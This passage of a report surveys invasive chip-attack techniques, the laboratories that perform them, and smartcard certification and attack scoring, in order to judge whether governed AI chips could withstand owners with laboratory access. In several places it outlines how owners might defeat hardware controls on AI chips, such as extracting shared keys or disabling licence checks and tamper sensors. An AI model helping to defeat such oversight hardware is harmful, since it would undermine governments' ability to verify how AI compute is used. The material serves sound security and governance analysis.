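# Laboratories that perform invasive attacks on chips, and whether their skills could be turned against governed AI chips

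## What is an invasive chip attack, and which laboratories perform one?

In an invasive chip attack, the attacker opens a chip's package and physically contacts, alters or removes parts of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. The aim is to read a secret stored on the chip or to change how the chip behaves. The tools mostly come from failure analysis, the industrial practice of opening and examining chips to find out why they failed, and many laboratories use them daily for lawful reasons. Some test smartcard chips before banks and governments rely on them. Others search a competitor's product for patent infringement, debug a faulty prototype or do academic research on hardware security.

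The same skills matter for proposals to govern AI through its hardware. A governed AI chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms that report, limit or verify how or where its owner uses it. A government might require such mechanisms on chips sold abroad, or two rival states might rely on them to check each other's promises about AI development. In either case, the party being controlled owns the chips, so it can take one to a laboratory, destroy it in an attack and try again with another. The mechanisms' effectiveness therefore depends on how well they resist an owner who has a laboratory.

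Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts such owners into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence costs would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software. Well-funded private groups in permissive jurisdictions could add selective physical attacks, using commercially available tools. States with specialised failure-analysis laboratories could realistically open chips, probe them and rewire them. The ranking is Ansari's judgement, and it assumes that states have these laboratories and companies don't. Whether that is true depends on who runs the laboratories and whom they work for.

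### What a governed AI chip has to protect

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), outlines one such chip. A hardened security module at its core checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. The licence is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and without it the module blocks the chip. Much of this already exists in ordinary products such as the iPhone, which uses similar mechanisms to prevent the installation of unauthorised applications. But CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically build the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

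The most obvious target on a governed AI chip is its cryptographic keys. A chip that signs statements about its own use needs a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the statements. Another target is the signed firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the two usual defences. Secure boot runs only code that carries the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection compares the code's version number with a stored value so that nobody can reinstall an old version with known flaws. Several proposed designs store keys and counters in antifuses, memory cells that a high voltage can write once and never erase, so the antifuses need protection too.

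The chip also has to protect its own sensors, because an attacker who disabled them could work on everything else undisturbed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. If the sensors detected tampering, the system would wipe the secret keys and could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem.

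### Invasive, semi-invasive and non-invasive attacks

Attacks on chips are usually classified by how far the attacker goes into the chip. *Semi-invasive attacks* (Skorobogatov, 2005), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, gave this classification its present form. In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the package closed and taps the chip's external wires or plugs the chip into a test circuit. Side-channel analysis, for example, recovers secrets from the chip's power use, emissions or timing. Fault injection disturbs the running chip with a voltage, electromagnetic or laser pulse to cause an error the attacker can use, and the voltage version doesn't require opening the package. Non-invasive attacks leave no trace. Finding one is slow because it usually takes detailed knowledge of the processor and its software, but others can then repeat it cheaply.

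Invasive attacks, by contrast, need little prior knowledge, and similar techniques work on a wide range of products. But each attack takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroys the chip's package.

In a semi-invasive attack, Skorobogatov's term, the attacker opens the package but leaves the circuit untouched. The passivation layer, a thin protective coating over the top wires, stays intact, and the attacker uses light, heat or radiation instead of needles. Skorobogatov concentrated on these attacks because academic researchers had far less money than industrial and government laboratories, and the work needs no laser cutter or ion-beam machine. His experiments showed that light aimed at the exposed die could change the state of an individual transistor. *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011), a lecture given in Newcastle, lists the equipment, which includes a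 simple chemical laboratory, a high-resolution optical microscope, lasers, ultraviolet lamps and an oscilloscope.

Practitioners do not always apply these categories consistently. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide for evaluators from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, calls laser fault injection semi-invasive in one paragraph and invasive in another.

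Skorobogatov observed that attackers often begin with invasive reverse engineering and use what they learn to devise a cheaper and faster non-invasive attack. So people with an oscilloscope may be able to break a chip that only a rich laboratory can take apart, if the laboratory shares its findings.

### From package to netlist

Every invasive job starts with exposing the die. Most packages are plastic, and laboratories dissolve them with acid. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that some packages have a cover that comes off mechanically, and that advanced packages, which may hold several dies under one metal lid, can need milling. A careful operator can expose the die and keep the chip working, which is necessary for any probing of a live chip.

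The next step depends on whether the laboratory needs the chip to keep working. If it does, and wants to reach the circuit from behind, technicians thin the silicon on the back of the die to a few tens of micrometres, and the chip can still run. If the laboratory wants a map of the circuit, it destroys the chip. Technicians often cut one sample straight through to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. They then delayer other samples, removing the layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombardment with ions. It is difficult to keep the surface flat and stop before the tool cuts into the layer below, and mistakes cannot be undone.

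As each layer is exposed, the laboratory images it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans the surface with an electron beam at a resolution of a few nanometres or better. Each image covers only a small patch, and Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CRESS* that a scan can run to 1,000 images. Software stitches the images into a mosaic of each layer and stacks the mosaics. It then identifies the wires, vertical connections and transistors, and uses them to assemble a netlist, which is a list of the circuit's logic gates and their connections.

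Hepp and colleagues call everything up to this point physical reverse engineering. The netlist is a vast graph of unlabeled gates, so an analyst can learn very little from it alone. Working out what the gates do is functional reverse engineering, and its steps have no fixed order. Analysts group gates into modules, trace the data paths and the control logic, and compare blocks with a library of known designs.

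Dust, leftover material and uneven polishing usually distort the images. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip and that people still have to correct the software's output by hand. Most published academic work covers process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology) more than a decade old.

### Reading and rewiring a live chip

Microprobing means touching the internal wires of a running chip with fine needles to read or force signals. The operator works under a microscope and first opens a small hole in the passivation layer, usually with a laser cutter. The operator normally probes the memory bus, because all the stored data passes along it and reading a memory cell directly is rarely practical. The chip usually keeps working, but the holes remain as evidence of the attack.

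A focused ion beam (FIB) instrument uses a narrow beam of ions to image, cut or deposit material on a chip. Using one to cut or join wires on a finished chip is called circuit edit. In 2005, attackers used FIBs mainly to make probing easier, by connecting a deeply buried signal to a pad on the surface that a needle could reach. An operator can also avoid a protective mesh on the front of the die by working from the back after it has been thinned. According to ENISA, such work can give an attacker access to secret data and control over internal signals, and can disconnect security features to make another attack easier. The attack often succeeds whatever software the chip runs, because it targets the hardware. ENISA places high-end FIBs in its most expensive equipment class, at over €200,000. The chip must still work after circuit edit, and every cut risks damaging the neighbouring circuitry.

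Other methods read a running chip without needles. In voltage-contrast imaging, the operator runs the chip inside an SEM, where wires appear brighter or darker depending on their voltage. Optical probing uses a laser or a sensitive camera to detect which transistors are active or what state they are in. It usually works through the back of the die, because silicon is partly transparent to infrared light. Skorobogatov already considered the back a very desirable way in, because metal layers covered 99% of the surface of modern chips. He classed such contactless methods as semi-invasive, and the chip normally survives them.

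Probing a chip while it runs matters especially for keys, because even a well-hidden key has to appear somewhere when the chip uses it. Petrie and Aarne make this point about physically unclonable functions, circuits that regenerate a key from tiny manufacturing differences instead of storing it. Passive scanning cannot easily find such a key, but when the chip recreates it, the secret information travels along buses and sits in registers, where microprobing or laser voltage probing (an optical technique) could read it.

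### Learning a design, reading a secret, changing behaviour

These techniques serve different ends, and a laboratory that is good at one may be poor at another.

A laboratory that wants to learn a chip's design can destroy as many chips as it likes, and what it learns applies to every chip of that design. It needs people who can prepare samples, process images and analyse netlists. A thief of intellectual property can stop once the design is known. In the scheme of Hepp and colleagues, an attacker who wants information held on the device, such as key material or user data, must then carry out a second attack. They grade the difficulty of this second attack by who could manage it, from a hobbyist, through an unspecialised and then a specialised laboratory, to a state.

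Reading a secret requires skill at finding the right wires or registers and measuring faint signals. The chip only has to keep running until the secret is extracted. The secret's value depends on how many devices share it. In ENISA's smartcard examples, extracting a master key shared by every card of a type compromises them all, but a week-long attack is useless if each card has its own key and the issuer cancels lost cards within days.

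Changing the behaviour of a chip that must keep working is the most demanding of these aims. The attacker has to understand the relevant part of the design, edit it precisely without harming anything else, and then repeat the edits on each additional chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes using this difficulty to protect AI chips. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across each chip, and each block would check licences with a public key. Because the key is public, extracting it would not help an attacker. A physical attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the ordinary logic beside them.

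Ansari concludes more generally that laboratory attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a highly capable actor. On this view, designers should make sure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, and need not make it impossible. The argument is persuasive for circuit edit, but much weaker where a laboratory has to succeed only once. Extracting a shared key or finding a design flaw in the netlist, for example, could compromise every chip of that type. Petrie and Aarne worry about a similar case, in which a chip needs secret firmware to run and one leaked copy unlocks all of an attacker's devices.

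### The laboratories and their customers

Karadağ and colleagues describe sample-preparation and imaging equipment that costs millions of dollars, and they find that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain assurance. The field has no broad hobbyist community like the one for software. But a laboratory doesn't have to own every tool. Skorobogatov did his FIB work on a machine in Cambridge's materials science department, and the pay-TV technology company NDS and the chip maker Hitachi helped him obtain some of his other equipment.

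He also thought that expense was a kind of safeguard. Laboratories able to break the most secure devices, he wrote, usually work with large chip makers or governments, or are funded by them, and do no work for untrustworthy customers. He made this remark in passing in 2005 and gave no evidence for it. But in the late 1990s, some pay-TV pirates got commercial reverse-engineering laboratories to reconstruct chips for them.

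The chip maker's consent affects what a laboratory's successful attacks prove. Laboratories licensed under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating product security, work with the developer's cooperation. They are officially called Information Technology Security Evaluation Facilities (ITSEFs). The developer may lend them "open samples", on which evaluators can run their own test code and bypass some of the protections. ENISA requires evaluators who use open samples to also estimate how hard the attack would have been without them. An outsider who buys a chip on the open market starts without the developer's help.

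The main kinds of laboratory differ as follows, though some organisations do more than one kind of work.

| Kind of laboratory | Who pays | What it normally attacks | Does the chip maker consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed smartcard evaluation laboratory (ITSEF) | The developer who wants a certificate | Smartcard chips and similar devices | Yes, and supplies samples and confidential documents |
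| FIPS 140 laboratory, which tests to the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules | The vendor who wants validation | Cryptographic modules | The module's vendor does |
| University or public research group | Research funders, sometimes industry | Microcontrollers, smartcards and programmable chips, often older ones | Often not |
| Teardown or reverse-engineering firm | Patent owners, competitors, market analysts | Commercial chips, including new ones | Usually not |
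| Contract failure-analysis laboratory | Chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers | Faulty parts and prototypes | Usually, since the customer often owns the design |
| Security consultancy | Product makers | Embedded devices and the chips in them | The product maker does for paid tests; often nobody does for the firm's own research |
| Chip maker's in-house laboratory | The chip maker | Its own products | Yes |
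| Government laboratory | The state | Chips of intelligence or military interest, and chips whose supply chain the state wants to check | Depends on the task |

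## What must a licensed smartcard laboratory own and know?

Licensed smartcard laboratories are the easiest of these organisations to describe, because European certifiers publish what a laboratory must own and know before they accept its results. A laboratory with a current licence should meet at least these requirements, even if it discloses little about itself. The rules exist because chip makers usually pay for the evaluations, while banks and governments rely on the certificates and need some assurance that a pass means the same at every laboratory.

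### How a laboratory gets its licence

For years, European states recognised one another's certificates under the SOG-IS (Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security) agreement. Each national scheme's certification body licensed laboratories, supervised their evaluations and issued the certificates. The steps for a new laboratory appear in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart cards and similar devices* (2020), one of the guides the participating certifiers agreed on.

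The laboratory first needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent basis in national law. It then sends the certification body written proof of its competence, including its quality system, security policy, equipment, methods, and a matrix of each staff member's skills. If the documents are in order, experts from the certification body visit the site. They work through the current catalogue of smartcard attacks, which certifiers, laboratories and chip makers maintain together, and test the staff and equipment on each class of attack. A laboratory that passes carries out a pilot evaluation under the scheme's rules, and only then receives its licence. The certification body repeats the assessment periodically.

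The European Union has since created its own scheme, the EUCC, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024). The EUCC reuses many of the SOG-IS technical documents but changes who approves a laboratory. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". According to *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), a laboratory needs only accreditation to work at "substantial", but to work at "high" it also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority, a supervisory body separate from the one that accredits it.

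Before authorising a laboratory, the authority must at least hold structured interviews and review one pilot evaluation. This minimum does not include the old site audit, though an authority may ask for more. The authority may also reuse evidence from an earlier national licence, so established laboratories do not have to start again. Other member states' authorities review its report. The authorisation lasts no longer than the accreditation, and the laboratory can renew it without another pilot.

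Accreditation has become more specific too. ISO/IEC 17025 covers almost any kind of testing, so ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025) interprets it for security laboratories. The current version applies to accreditations that national bodies issue or review after 8 July 2025.

The Dutch national authority has authorised a company called TrustCB as a certification body at both levels. TrustCB licenses laboratories, and calls a laboratory "provisionally licensed" for a scheme until it has completed its first evaluation under that scheme. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) already lists secure chips from the Dutch manufacturer NXP that the laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated at AVA_VAN.5, the highest Common Criteria level of vulnerability analysis. A product passes at this level only if it resists attackers with "high attack potential", a rating based on points for the time, expertise,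 knowledge, samples and equipment that an attack needs.

### The equipment

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) carries the older technical requirements into the EUCC. It lists nine categories of equipment for evaluating a chip. Four of them are the basis of invasive work:

- chemical and mechanical tools for preparing samples
- imaging equipment, including an SEM
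- tools for physical manipulation, such as a probe station and a FIB
- software for analysing a chip's layout

The other categories cover side-channel analysis; fault injection with pulse generators and lasers; control of voltage, clock and temperature; and testing of interfaces and protocols.

A laboratory must have unlimited access to the tools it needs for these attacks and must own most of them, but ENISA does not specify which ones. A laboratory could therefore own dozens of cheaper tools and use someone else's FIB, so a smartcard licence does not by itself prove that a laboratory owns one.

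The ownership rule is fairly recent. Common Criteria's *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2013) required only unrestricted access to the tools. It also sorted them into three classes, and its examples show that much of the work needs no exotic machine. "Standard" equipment included an ordinary microscope, an oscilloscope and a card reader, while "specialised" equipment included microprobing stations, laser cutters, and etching and grinding tools. Only the SEM, the FIB and a few comparable instruments were "bespoke".

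These classes also determine which equipment evaluators must be able to operate themselves. This includes standard and specialised equipment, as appropriate. For bespoke equipment, they need to understand the physics and the machine's capabilities, but may instruct a trained operator to run it. ENISA warns that the evaluator's purpose may differ from what the operator expects. For instance, a FIB operator used to repairing prototypes might not think of cutting a wire to disable a sensor.

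The person who runs the machine thus need not be the one who knows what to attack. A team would need both skills, but its machine operator could come from ordinary failure analysis and know nothing about smartcards.

Much certification work does not require the most expensive equipment. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory tests new software on a chip that already has a certificate. It still tries side-channel attacks and fault injection, because careless software can expose weaknesses in the chip. But ENISA does not expect the laboratory to use bespoke failure-analysis tools, since the chip's physical resistance has already been tested. The number of smartcard certificates may therefore greatly overstate the amount of invasive work done.

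### Borrowed machines and subcontractors

The SOG-IS rules allow a laboratory to use equipment at another organisation's premises if that organisation is independent of both the laboratory and the product's maker. The laboratory remains responsible for the result, and it must describe the arrangement in its evaluation plan and have the certification body approve it. If the equipment is bespoke, the evaluator must be present and instruct the operator. The laboratory must protect the maker's information and samples and its own know-how, and take further measures if a chip has to stay overnight.

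Subcontracting part of the evaluation itself is harder. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's 2020 rules, the subcontractor must be another accredited smartcard laboratory, and the first laboratory can't use the subcontractor to make up for its own lack of competence. The first laboratory may subcontract only part of the vulnerability analysis. The 2013 requirements allowed any competent subcontractor, such as one that met the international standard for the work.

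ENISA's 2023 requirements for smartcards contain no rules on subcontractors or third-party equipment. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers products such as payment terminals, has a section on both. Smartcard laboratories must still meet the conditions for subcontracting in ISO/IEC 17025.

These rules show that renting time on a FIB was common enough for certifiers to regulate it. They protect the chip maker by requiring an evaluator to supervise the work and a certifier to approve it. Someone outside the certification system who rented the same machine would face neither requirement, although the machine's owner might ask questions.

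### What the evaluators have to know

An evaluator needs a working knowledge of several fields, including semiconductor physics, chip materials and manufacturing steps, the physical layout of logic gates and memory cells, digital and analogue circuit design, and microcontroller architecture. Evaluators must also be able to read circuit diagrams and hardware design code, and to follow a design from there to the finished silicon.

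Evaluators also need to know cryptography, and enough probability theory to judge a random number generator. They write their own test programs, modify card readers to run a chip under abnormal conditions, open chip packages and remove metal layers. They have to know the standard attacks, adapt and combine them for a particular chip, and in principle invent new ones. One person could hardly master all of this equally well, and the SOG-IS competence matrix lets a laboratory show how its staff collectively cover the field.

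According to the 2020 rules, this knowledge "cannot be gathered through short-term training but requires years of relevant experience". The 2013 requirements contain nearly the same sentence. Neither document supports the claim with data or specifies how many years. Established laboratories and smartcard vendors contributed to the 2013 text, and they had some interest in describing their trade as hard to enter. Still, the claim is plausible for an evaluator who must master the whole syllabus, because the syllabus is so broad. It is less convincing for someone who only has to carry out one step of one attack, such as a FIB operator with years of practice in another industry.

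### An evaluation from inside

An evaluation starts with a contract. The sponsor, often the product's developer, chooses a laboratory through a tender or by direct contact and negotiates the price, timetable and any non-disclosure agreement. The parties then agree on a security target, a document that defines what the laboratory will test and against which requirements. The certification body approves the scope, follows the work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

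The maker then hands over material that an outside attacker would have to steal or reconstruct. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024) describes a typical evaluation that includes AVA_VAN.5, in which the evaluators receive the functional specification, the design, an explanation of the security architecture and the implementation itself. The implementation is source code for software and can be circuit diagrams or hardware design code for a chip. Evaluators also visit the development site and, if the chip is part of the evaluation, the factory. The maker may supply open samples.

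The laboratory begins with a list of potential vulnerabilities, which it draws from the state of the art and its own research. The design documents then change the list in three ways:

- **Removing attacks.** If the evaluators judge a countermeasure adequate, they can drop the attack it was meant to stop. For a well-known attack they must justify this to the certification body, and in case of doubt the attack stays on the list.
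- **Adding attacks.** Suppose that the source code makes only a single check before releasing critical information, and that the evaluators know a disturbance that inverts such a check. They would then try to build an attack around this weakness.
- **Tuning attacks.** A general technique such as power analysis can target different points in a calculation. The code and the chip's characteristics help evaluators choose where to measure and how to process the signal.

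The laboratory then runs the tests and calculates a score for each attack that succeeds. If the score is at or below the level that the product is supposed to withstand, the product fails. If it is higher, the attack becomes a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. The laboratory may also skip an attack that would clearly score above that level, if the certification body agrees. A chip can therefore be certified at AVA_VAN.5 even if there are known ways to break it, as long as they are difficult enough.

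The guide gives six months as achievable for a whole evaluation, excluding that of the chip, whose results are already available. A new chip would also need its own physical tests. The six months are the time from start to finish and don't measure the labour involved. The figure assumes that developers know the Common Criteria and deliver everything on time, and that the laboratory has enough evaluators who know the type of application.

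According to the guide, the difference between testing with knowledge of the design and black-box testing, in which the tester has no inside information, "is not just time or testing effort". Evaluators who know the design may choose a completely different attack. An outsider might have to delayer several governed AI chips just to find the relevant circuit, so the same evaluators would probably do worse without the design information.

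In one respect, evaluations understate what evaluators could do, because they work to a contract and a timetable and do not have to pursue attacks beyond the target score. A state that wanted one particular key could let a similar team work for years. It could also try to steal the design documents, which would give its team much of the information evaluators have.

### The main laboratories

Several official lists show who holds a licence, but a Common Criteria (CC) licence alone does not imply any ability to attack chips. The *List of CC/ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria) testing laboratories* from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, shows that firms such as atsec and secuvera have only a general licence, while Deutsche Telekom Security, SRC Security Research & Consulting and SGS Digital Trust Services have licences that cover smartcards. Some of the licences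 on this list were due for renewal during 2026.

Laboratories also work across borders. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme and National IT Evaluation Scheme Approved Labs* includes firms in Munich, Delft and Essen. One of the Delft laboratories is Riscure, which now belongs to the American test-equipment maker Keysight and appears under both names in the agency's *CLS(MD) Approved Laboratories*, a list for medical devices. In France, CEA-Leti, Serma and Thales were among the laboratories that wrote *Inter-CESTI*, an account of a 2019 joint exercise, with the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.

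| Laboratory | Owner | Sites | Published licence or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS Brightsight | SGS, a Swiss testing group | Ten in Europe, Asia and the United States; head office in Delft | TrustCB: smartcards up to EAL7, the highest of seven assurance levels |
| SGS Digital Trust Services | SGS | Germany | BSI: smartcards |
| Deutsche Telekom Security | Deutsche Telekom | Germany | BSI: smartcards and hardware devices |
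| TÜViT | TÜV NORD GROUP, a German testing group | Essen | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore: approved laboratory |
| Riscure | Keysight | Delft | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore: approved laboratory |
| CEA-Leti | CEA, a French public research organisation | Grenoble | *Inter-CESTI*: French national scheme, 2019 |
| Serma | Serma group | France | *Inter-CESTI*: French national scheme, 2019 |
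| Applus+ Laboratories | Applus+, a Spanish testing group | Bellaterra, near Barcelona | TrustCB: licensed laboratory |

Brightsight dates from 1984 and calls itself the largest independent security evaluation laboratory in the world. *SGS Brightsight*, a profile on the website of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, lists ten sites: Delft, Barcelona, Madrid, Meyreuil in France, Graz in Austria, Beijing, Shanghai, Singapore, and Columbia and Clackamas in the United States. An older company profile, DevelopmentAid's *SGS Brightsight*, lists seven sites, of which only Beijing and Taipei are in Asia.

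Brightsight thus has two laboratories in mainland China. The profile does not list equipment or tasks by site, so it does not show whether the company does invasive work at either one. A site that tests payment software would count as a laboratory even if it had no FIB.

Brightsight has advertised more than 170 evaluators and 55 test set-ups. These are marketing figures for the whole company, and they aren't broken down by evaluators' speciality or type of set-up. Brightsight also evaluates general IT products, so probably far fewer than 170 of its staff could plan an attack with a FIB.

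Comparable figures for its competitors are scarce. Companies have little reason to publish them, and the EUCC does not require them to. National authorities must report each laboratory's address, accreditation and authorisation, including the highest level of vulnerability analysis it may perform, but not how many evaluators it employs or which machines it owns. ENISA counted 1,864 Common Criteria certificates from European laboratories by November 2017, at a rate of around 150 a year. That total covers every kind of product, which suggests that the profession is small and that only some of its members have experience of invasive attacks on chips.

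### Ten French laboratories attack the same device

A licence sets a minimum, but laboratories may differ widely above it. One of the few public comparisons comes from France, where in 2019 ANSSI set a common challenge for all ten laboratories licensed under the CSPN, a national certification scheme separate from the Common Criteria. The ten ranged from software specialists to laboratories that normally tested smartcards and other hardware, and only some also had Common Criteria licences.

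The target was WooKey, an encrypted USB storage device that ANSSI had developed and whose hardware and software designs are public. The user unlocks it with a smartcard and two PINs entered on a touchscreen. Each laboratory received one locked device and one open device with its debugging connection enabled, with matching smartcards. ANSSI deliberately gave the laboratories work outside their specialities, assigning mostly hardware attacks to those that usually tested software and more software testing to the hardware laboratories.

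The article describes 15 lines of attack, some of which led to no usable weakness. One laboratory found a flaw in the cryptographic protocol that let an attacker work out the first PIN by trying every possibility. Several attacks targeted the bootloader, which checks the firmware's integrity and prevents the installation of older versions. Designers of governed AI chips want to rely on similar checks, but WooKey performs them on an ordinary microcontroller with little resistance to fault injection.

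In one attack on WooKey, evaluators used voltage pulses to bypass two protections against reading the device's memory. The first pulse worked in 1.5% of attempts, the second in about 10%, and the two together in only 0.1%. That was enough to extract 16 bytes of firmware and confirm that the attack worked. WooKey's developers then made the program repeat its check several times, and the evaluators found no practical way to bypass the new version.

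On a development board running at about a tenth of the device's normal clock speed, electromagnetic pulses bypassed the integrity check after 500 attempts, and tuning raised the success rate to 7%. But the same technique failed against the memory protection that voltage pulses had defeated. A campaign of 150,000 attempts had no successes, and the chip stopped working during a second campaign of 360,000.

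The time allowed was short. The review of the smartcard programs took around 20 person-days. The evaluators who tried to pick up the device's radio emissions had four days and were not experts in the technique. They detected signals as the user entered a PIN but did not recover the PIN.

*Inter-CESTI* concludes that all ten laboratories could carry out software, hardware and mixed attacks efficiently, even outside their own specialities, and that physical attacks were quite easy with cheap equipment. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger, because the paper gives the methods and success rates, and some of the tools cost only a few hundred euros.

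The exercise is much less useful for comparing the laboratories. ANSSI, the French certification body, assigned them different tests, and the article neither attributes each result to a laboratory nor ranks the laboratories. The authors also selected the results they considered most relevant, so they could have left out a weak performance. And they had a stake in the conclusion, since ANSSI was considering a new licence category for hardware devices that the laboratories could then apply for. ANSSI holds such challenges every year and presumably knows far more about the differences than it publishes.

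The exercise provides no evidence about invasive skill, because ANSSI excluded lasers, FIBs and the chemical opening of chips as too demanding for the CSPN. Software specialists learned to disturb a microcontroller within a limited project, but the certifiers' insistence on years of experience suggests that they could not have learned to delayer or rewire a chip as quickly.

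## How do smartcard laboratories share attacks and score their difficulty?

Two laboratories can reach the same verdict on a chip only if they try the same attacks and agree on how hard each one is. For smartcards, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) maintains a shared catalogue of attacks and a points scale for attack potential. Its members include certifiers, laboratories and chip makers, many of them competitors. Whether a chip meets AVA_VAN.5 depends on the points scale, so anyone who required a governed AI chip to pass at the same level would in effect adopt JHAS's idea of a capable attacker.

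### From ISCI to JHAS

JHAS grew out of the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), an informal group of chip makers, card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Merle, then technical manager of CEA-Leti's evaluation laboratory, described the group's aims on its behalf in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*. The members wanted laboratories to interpret the Common Criteria the same way and produce comparable results, and they wanted to promote certification. They thought smartcards needed their own rating scale because attack research moved very quickly and powerful attacks were not always expensive.

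European certifiers later brought the group into their own structure. Guerin (2013), of the card maker Gemalto, presented an organisation chart at a Common Criteria conference. It shows JHAS as ISCI's second working group, under the SOG-IS agreement's Joint Interpretation Working Group. CCDB's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), an earlier edition of the scoring rules, credits the companies and five government agencies, from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

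Eurosmart, a Brussels trade association for the digital security industry, now operates JHAS. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* calls the group "industry-led" and names its director as Laurent di Russo of STMicroelectronics, which sells smartcard chips. The group's experts come from certification bodies, laboratories, developers, end users and related certification schemes. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard*, a tutorial by Lomne (2016), who was then at ANSSI, mentions strict membership rules and regular exchanges with EMVCo, a payment-card body with its own certification scheme. JHAS sometimes invites outsiders to speak. Researchers from three universities presented work on side-channel attacks to more than 60 experts, according to QARC's *Side-Channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in PQC Implementations*.

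JHAS has no legal authority over the EUCC, so its scoring rules reach the scheme in stages. ENISA adapts the Joint Interpretation Library's version, a group of national certification authorities endorses the result, and the Commission adds it to the scheme by regulation. The national authorities endorsed the current version in March 2025, but it became binding only through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, adopted that December. Evaluations already under way could continue under the old rules.

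The industry finds this too slow. Eurosmart's *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), state-of-the-art documents* (2024) says the cumbersome process kept the scheme's lists of documents out of date. The EU is now revising the law behind the scheme, and Eurosmart supports a proposal to let ENISA issue technical specifications instead.

### A public scale and a restricted catalogue

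JHAS maintains two main documents. One is public and sets out how evaluators score an attack. The other, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, describes the attacks and is confidential. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Biometric Card* (2023), a guide to testing cards with fingerprint sensors, cites version 2.5 of the confidential document, dated May 2022. The main headings of an early version are public. Schröder, in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, listed eleven, including physical attacks, attacks on sensors, attacks on random number generators and malformed Java Card applications. ENISA's scoring document outlines similar categories, but refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and example scores.

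JHAS has also written guidance on testing a secure subsystem within a system-on-chip, a large chip that combines many functions. Such a subsystem is closer to the security module of a governed AI chip than a smartcard is.

New attacks take time to become part of an evaluation. *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012), written by the technical manager of the British laboratory SiVenture, describes the process. Someone first demonstrates the attack in ideal conditions and refines the practical details, while certifiers can do little but follow the work. Laboratories and developers then build test benches for it. Only then is the attack mature enough for JHAS to agree on example scores and for certifiers to make it a clear requirement. Early FIB edits and probing went through this process, as did laser attacks from the back of the chip and, later, reverse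 engineering and circuit edits from the back. A state laboratory with a new technique could therefore be ahead of the catalogue for some time, even if JHAS works well.

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing the catalogue would help attackers. Eurosmart's *Response to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the EU Cybersecurity* (2026) asks the EU to keep such catalogues restricted because they contain highly sensitive information about attack methods. The scoring rules support this argument, since they are based on the assumption that an attacker with good instructions usually needs less time and skill than the person who devised the attack. Secrecy also makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. Boswell named the "stealing" of ideas and staff, and damage to reputations, among the risks of collaboration. Even the examples that Schröder presented for JHAS used theoretical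 chips with publicly known countermeasures, to avoid exposing any maker's design.

Outsiders cannot check which attacks the catalogue omits, how quickly JHAS updates it, or whether its example scores are too generous. JHAS's members include companies that need their products to pass and that pay the laboratories. A maker benefits if the group scores an attack that threatens its product just above the pass mark.

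Some safeguards exist against this, though they don't prove that the scores are right. Government certifiers sit on JHAS, as do end users, who want secure products. In an individual evaluation, the developer may challenge a score, but if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

The arrangement seems reasonable for bank cards. It would be harder to get rival states to accept it in a treaty, because a government outside the group would have to trust a catalogue it could not read. Dozens of people at competing organisations also need access to the catalogue, which probably makes it difficult to keep secret from a determined intelligence service.

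GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and software, has a similar expert group. Any member organisation, wherever it is based, may send up to two people if they have suitable expertise and sign a non-disclosure agreement (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). The group plans to produce its own catalogue of hardware and software attacks. It scores attacks on the JHAS scale, although O'Donoghue, who chairs the group, thinks the scale fits many modern devices badly.

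### Scoring an attack twice

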